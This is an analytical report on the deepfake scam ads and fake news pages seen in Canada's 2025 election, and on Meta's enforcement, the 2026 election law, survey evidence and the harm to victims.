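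According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about US$135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit. According to Fortune (2025), before shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact". Meta decided against checking every advertiser's identity, which would have cost about US$2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its total revenue from losing advertisers who did not pass.

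There is good evidence that Meta accepted some fraud because preventing it was expensive. That charge is more accurate than saying Meta wanted the scams. Reuters published only extracts from the documents, and Stone says they present a selective view. He also cites a 58 per cent fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. But reports can fall because users give up on reporting, and in October 2025 the Observatory judged that fraudulent ads were as prevalent on Facebook as they had been during the election.

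The Observatory's October report also noted that Meta was facing a class action in Quebec over fraudulent ads. By the end of 2025 the European Commission had formally asked Meta how it manages the risks of scam ads, and a Commission spokesperson said there were "doubts about compliance".

### The Observatory's recommendations and the 2026 Act

In April 2025 Lavigne and colleagues asked platforms to verify political advertisers and anyone whose ads refer to news organisations, to review new advertisers more strictly, and to publish what they remove. They also wanted Meta to tell Canadians in their feeds that it restricts news. They wanted the next government to pass a law requiring disclosure for all political and financial ads at all times, including the advertiser's verified identity. The law would also let regulators audit platforms and penalise repeated violations. If it didn't cover financial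 ads, scammers could avoid the rules by leaving politicians out of their ads.

Parliament has since changed the law, but in a different way. The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), formerly Bill C-25, received royal assent on 18 June 2026. Its deepfake rules are already in force, and the Act specifically applies them even to an election called within six months of assent. Only its changes to electoral district names were set to start later.

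The Act closes a gap in the old impersonation offence. Riehl (2026) explains in *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* that the offence used to cover people who falsely presented themselves, or someone else, as a candidate. Someone who makes a deepfake of Carney does neither. According to the Government of Canada, the new offence covers anyone who, "with intent to mislead", creates or distributes an image or voice imitation likely to pass for a party leader, a candidate or an election official. Obvious parody and satire are exempt.

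A scammer with a financial motive can still commit the offence, because it requires an intent to mislead, not an intent to affect the election. Someone who uses a deepfake of Carney to make false promises clearly intends to mislead. The section does not limit the offence to campaigns, so it would also cover the Carney ads that continued after the vote. But it protects only the people it lists, so it would not cover a fake CBC article without a deepfake, a deepfake of Rosemary Barton, or the picture of Doug Ford, who leads a provincial party. A separate offence covers material falsely presented as coming from a party or candidate, but not from a broadcaster. That offence might apply to the pages with the Liberal logo.

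In principle, the law also covers foreign advertisers, because these offences apply "inside and outside Canada". The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces election law, can now share information about investigations with foreign governments under a formal arrangement. That could help once investigators have a suspect, but nobody has publicly identified the people behind the 2025 ads.

The Act does much less about platforms. Meta distributes the deepfakes, but a prosecutor would have to prove that it intended to mislead, and selling ad space through an automated system is poor evidence of that. Election law also bans selling ad space to certain foreigners for election ads. As first introduced, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-25* (2026) extended this ban to other partisan ads. A headline about Carney destroying Poilievre's argument might count as election advertising regardless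 of its author's intent. But the seller must act "for the purpose of enabling" the foreigner to run such an ad, which would be hard to prove against a company that had not checked the buyer's identity. The bill contained no duty to verify advertisers, no disclosure rule for financial ads and no audits of platforms.

Wesley Wark criticized the bill more broadly in *Ottawa's Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*, arguing that it left many recommendations of Canada's foreign interference inquiry unmet.

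An injunction may be the Act's most useful tool against a platform. During an election period, the Commissioner can ask a court for an order against a "person or entity" that is breaking the law or is likely to, according to enforcement provisions published by the Government of Canada. The court must normally give 48 hours' notice but can skip this in urgent cases. Money Mindset's ads each ran for four hours at most, so an order against a single ad would usually come too late. An order requiring Meta to block further copies of a known deepfake would be more useful, but the Commissioner would have to persuade a court that Meta itself was breaking the law or was likely to.

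## How many Canadians saw the fakes, and what harm they did

By the last week of the campaign, journalists and the Observatory were both reporting that about a quarter of Canadians had seen the scam ads, but that figure comes from a survey that had no questions about the ads.

### The April survey

The Observatory surveyed about 200 Canadians a day during the campaign with the polling firm Leger. From 3 April, it asked whether they had seen a social media post or web page in the past month that "falsely presented itself as a legitimate news source" by imitating its name, logo or design. In results Lavigne and colleagues published on 18 April, 24 per cent of 2,656 respondents said yes, 51 per cent said no and 24 per cent were unsure. Of those who said yes, 60 per cent had recognised the fake immediately and 40 per cent only later. The October report gives the split as 58 to 42, a difference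 well within sampling error for a group this small.

Twenty-four per cent of the sample is about 637 people. About 255 of them (40 per cent), or roughly one in ten of all respondents, recalled being fooled at first. That may overstate how many believed a fake, since someone who scrolled past without thinking and realised later that it was fake would have given the same answer.

The question did not mention Carney, deepfakes, investments, Facebook or advertising. A respondent could honestly have answered yes after seeing a fake La Presse page on X, or after mistaking a real CBC story for an imitation. Later accounts of the result were more specific than the question. On 14 April Patriquin reported it as being about content Canadians had seen on Facebook. On 25 April Patriquin and Temperton reported that nearly a quarter of Canadians had seen "the fake Facebook ads". The same day, in the Observatory's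 second report, Lavigne and colleagues wrote that one in four had encountered "these fake ads" while scrolling Facebook.

The share saying yes also barely changed, at 24 per cent in the October report, although the number of known pages had more than doubled since mid-April. Answers to a question about the past month would be slow to reflect a surge, and the page count may overstate how fast the operation grew. But one would also expect little change if many respondents were remembering other imitations.

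A more basic problem with the recognition figures is that they leave out anyone who took a fake for real news and never learned otherwise. Everyone who said yes had recognised the fake by the time of the survey, so the 60 and 40 per cent show only how quickly they did so.

The Observatory acknowledges this and thinks the unsure group probably includes some people who were fooled. If everyone in that group had seen a fake without realising it, the share of exposed people who recognised one immediately would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, because many of them may have forgotten what they saw. But the 30 per cent figure still leaves out anyone who confidently answered no because a fake had fooled them. The first report's claim that "most Canadians recognize the content as fake" is therefore stronger than the survey supports.

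### Comments, spending and views

Lavigne and colleagues read 770 public comments on the ads, and about three quarters called the content fake. They caution that people who spot a fake may be more likely to comment. A viewer who believes the ad and fills in the contact form may not comment.

Many of the remaining comments attacked Carney, the Liberals or the CBC, and it is hard to tell what their writers believed. Patriquin and Temperton quote "Carney will kill any hope our children have" as a sign that the ads fooled some people, but someone who already disliked Carney could have written that under any picture of him.

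Meta's Ad Library lacked audience figures for most of the ads, so the best data come from Money Mindset's five ads, which cost about C$1,000 in total and got around 10,000 impressions, or about ten cents per impression. That price allows a rough check on the survey's 24 per cent, which would be over seven million people, since Canada has more than 30 million adults. Showing each of them one ad at that price would have cost more than C$700,000, but the Observatory estimated that the whole campaign cost "tens of thousands of dollars or more".

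The gap does not prove the survey wrong, since the true total could be much higher. Money Mindset may also have paid an unusually high price, because its French-language ads drew little engagement compared with the English ones. The Logic's *Social media rife with scams, foreign interference during federal election campaign* reports that Reset Tech found election-themed scam ads were widespread on Meta and X. Still, the check is another reason to doubt that a quarter of Canadians saw these ads.

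The largest ad the Observatory found had more than 6,000 reactions, comments and shares. Using studies based on privileged access to Facebook data, the Observatory inferred that the ad had been viewed more than 100,000 times. This assumes that people interacted with the ad about as often as with the content in those studies. If hundreds of people post warnings on an ad, it could easily get more interactions per view, which would make the estimate too high. The Observatory reported "approximately 100,000 views" in April but more than 100,000 Canadians in October. The April wording is safer because one person can account for several views.

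### The case that deepfakes mattered little

Halfway through the campaign, Heidi Tworek, a public policy professor at the University of British Columbia, said there did not appear to be much AI-generated material on social media, though it might be circulating in private channels, according to CTV News' *Surprises and old patterns* (2025). Tworek thought Canada's small population, weak dollar and public warnings about misinformation had made it hard to profit from fakes there. That argument applies better to people who earn advertising revenue from large audiences than to the investment scheme, which needed only a few people to send money. CTV also cited a study from the same university, which found that AI content had spread in recent elections without persuading voters.

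Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April, and ran the images through software trained to detect AI-generated pictures. It flagged 5.9 per cent of them, with the highest rate on X (7.9 per cent) and the lowest on Bluesky (2.2 per cent). However, they count any AI-made image as a deepfake, including art that has nothing to do with politics.

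In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, the software detected 77.9 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the real images. Correcting for both errors raises the overall estimate from 5.9 to about 6.6 per cent.

The deepfakes had little reach. On X they drew 0.5 per cent of all views, and the politically harmful ones drew 0.1 per cent. Livernoche and colleagues describe most of the deepfakes as benign or non-political, but by their own count these made up 49.4 per cent. Deepfakes made up 9.2 per cent of the images shared by right-leaning accounts and 3.9 per cent of those shared by left-leaning accounts, partly because so many of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky. On X alone, the figures were 9.7 and 6.5 per cent. Realistic fabricated images, the category closest to fake news reports, were less common but got more views than most other political categories.

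This is good evidence that AI-made images did not dominate political discussion on X. It counts against the broader language in the Observatory's October report, which describes fake CBC and CTV content as "distorting political debate". But it doesn't test the Observatory's findings about the scam ads, because Livernoche and colleagues didn't study Facebook, video or paid advertising. They also left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers to limit spam. Three quarters of the scam pages that the Observatory examined had fewer than ten followers, so the same filter would have removed most of them. Small accounts on X usually get few views, but a Facebook page with few followers can still reach many people by buying ads.

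The lack of video also matters. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes a TikTok video that began spreading quickly on 27 April, the day before the vote. In it, a fake Carney announces that the government will soon phase out older vehicles. The video got more than two million views, about twenty times the Observatory's estimate for the largest scam ad. Its creator had labelled it as AI-generated, and the name of the voice-cloning tool appeared on screen, but some commenters still thought it was real.

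That video is weak evidence of an effect on the election, though. DFRLab attributes its spread partly to worried viewers in the United States, who could not vote in Canada. The two most popular copies on X, with about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views, appeared on 4 May, after the election. A TikTok commentary posted on 5 May repeated the false claim without the footage and got almost four million views.

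### Votes, trust and savings

Bridgman called the situation on Facebook "dystopian" but said in the same interview that there was no evidence yet that Canadians were being manipulated. "Dystopian" described what Facebook was showing people, not whether it changed their minds. He gave the public some of the credit, saying in the same Canadian Press article, which CHCH republished, that Canadians had become much more aware of deepfakes and foreign interference.

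The Observatory's case that the ads did not change the result rests mainly on earlier research. Seeing a few ads has little effect on how people vote, because they interpret what they see through the political views they already hold. The direction of any effect is also unclear. A headline in which Carney destroys Poilievre's argument might help Carney with a reader who believes it, but hurt him with one who thinks the Liberals paid for it. Nobody has compared the votes of people who saw the ads with those of similar people who did not, so a small effect remains possible, though a large one is very unlikely.

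There is more reason to worry that the fakes damaged trust, but no one has measured this well. Some commenters took the ads for foreign interference, and a prominent influencer claimed in a popular video that they broke election rules and could affect the result. The CBC told Patriquin and Temperton that such fakes put trust in legitimate news outlets at risk. Bridgman told Lowey that trust in traditional media had fallen by about ten points in five years, which he called "a massive shift". Most of that fall must have come before these ads, so it doesn't measure their effect.

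The October report records a small fall in trust in Elections Canada among Conservative supporters after the vote, but links it to the wave of election fraud claims, not the ads. Its figures are also inconsistent. One passage describes a three-point decline, while another gives the change as "54% to 61%", which would be an increase. The Observatory interviewed 2,078 people both before and after the election, so it could have checked whether trust fell more among those who recalled an imitation news source. The result would still be hard to interpret, because people who already distrust the media may be quicker to call something fake.

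The harm to victims is much more direct. Foran (2026), in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*, reports that Judy Skene, an 86-year-old from Sault Ste. Marie, saw a Facebook ad in the summer of 2025 in which a deepfake of Carney said the Bank of Canada would back a $350 investment. After she paid, a caller said the money had already tripled. Over the next few months she invested everything she had and took out a $300,000 mortgage on her condominium, while a fake account showed her money almost doubling. She lost more than $900,000, and her condo fees and insurance payments began to bounce.

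Skene saw the ad after the election, and nobody has shown that the same operators were behind it. But it used the same face, platform and first payment as the campaign version. The case also shows that a victim can lose more than the $350 deposit. No one has published the total losses from the ads that ran during the campaign.

High recognition rates do much less to prevent fraud than to prevent political harm. A political fake that 99 per cent of viewers dismiss will rarely change an election, but a scam ad with the same failure rate can still make money. Three deposits of $350 from about 10,000 impressions would have covered the cost of Money Mindset's five ads, even before the operators asked those victims for more. The ads could therefore have ruined some Canadians financially even if Bridgman is right that Canadians were not easily fooled.

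### The level 2 grade

When the network first raised its threat level over the ads in mid-April, its project director, Jennie Phillips, told Patriquin that their spread could affect how people saw parties and candidates, and so the election's outcome. By October the Observatory had concluded that the outcome was not compromised, but it kept the incident at level 2 (moderate). It cited the scale of the ads, their use of deepfakes, and divisive content that put confidence in the leaders and the election at risk.

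The Observatory's researchers grade an incident by how far it has spread, how complex it is, what harm it could do and how large a response it needs. The grade is therefore not a finding that the ads did moderate harm. At level 2, the researchers expect noticeable activity on one or two platforms and some media attention. At level 3, they expect rapid spread across several platforms, major media coverage, and a potential to undermine the election or severely damage public trust.

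Level 2 seems about right, because the Observatory found far fewer of the ads on X and YouTube than on Facebook, and there was little sign that they could undermine the election itself. On some of the criteria they might have deserved a higher grade, since they also ran on X, YouTube and Instagram, and The New York Times and The Guardian covered them. The Observatory's explanation is weaker on the victims. Its criteria for level 2 include "potentially significant risk to specific groups", which describes people like Skene well, but its reasons for the grade are all political.

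### The "warning stage" and the 2026 networks

The October report described AI-generated misinformation as being at a "warning stage". The misinformation's effect on votes appeared limited, but its quality and volume were rising, platforms were slow to respond, and anyone could copy the methods cheaply. The Observatory warned that later stages could be "catastrophic" for public opinion and trust in future elections. It has since described three large networks in reports that Bridgman co-wrote.

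*Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, April 2026) described 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's separation from Canada and had nearly 40 million views. The channels used AI voices, AI avatars and paid actors. About 7 per cent of their one-minute segments that mentioned Alberta favoured joining the United States, compared with 0.6 per cent on genuine separatist channels. Ross and colleagues could not establish who ran the channels or why. The channels kept publishing after the report came out, according to The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026), and Bridgman said polarising topics like this one were lucrative for the channels' makers.

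The network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, was bigger. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, counted 355,296 of the network's posts and more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares since 2025. Those totals cover several countries. Of the 5,894 posts they checked from the pages about Canadian news, 54 per cent were false or unsupported.

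The third network is the most relevant to the warning because it used deepfakes heavily. Steel (2026) described it in *Stolen Faces* as at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took footage of real influencers, redrew their lips with AI and gave them new voices. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, a period that included Alberta's referendum and Quebec's election, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which were played 22.1 million times. Their output rose from two videos a day to 108. TikTok had labelled only 4 per cent of the videos made from real creators' footage as AI-generated, and all the accounts were still active a week after data collection ended.

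The warning has held up well on volume and enforcement. It is harder to tell how fast the problem grew, because the Observatory counted pages and ad impressions in 2025 but views, plays and interactions in 2026, and it may also have become better at finding such networks. The new networks also worked differently from the scam, building audiences with ordinary posts instead of buying ads.

None of this shows that the videos persuaded anyone. A play may last only a second. The network's TikTok accounts had 16,055 followers registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States, so much of the audience may have been American. One invented story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump, drew 5.1 million plays, almost a quarter of the total. The scripts also contradicted one another. One account used the same clip of the influencer Andrei Jikh in two videos, one saying that Canada's economy was collapsing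 and the other that the country was building a future beyond the United States. Someone trying to win Canadians over to one position would probably be more consistent, though contradictory messages could suit an operator who wanted attention or division. Steel found no visible way for the network to make money and drew no conclusion about its purpose.

The best sign that people could still spot these fakes comes from Cole Bennett, an Alberta political commentator and one of the influencers whose faces the network used. He learned of the videos because followers sent them to him, according to *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026). But those followers already knew what Bennett sounded like and what he tended to say, unlike a stranger who came across the same video on TikTok.
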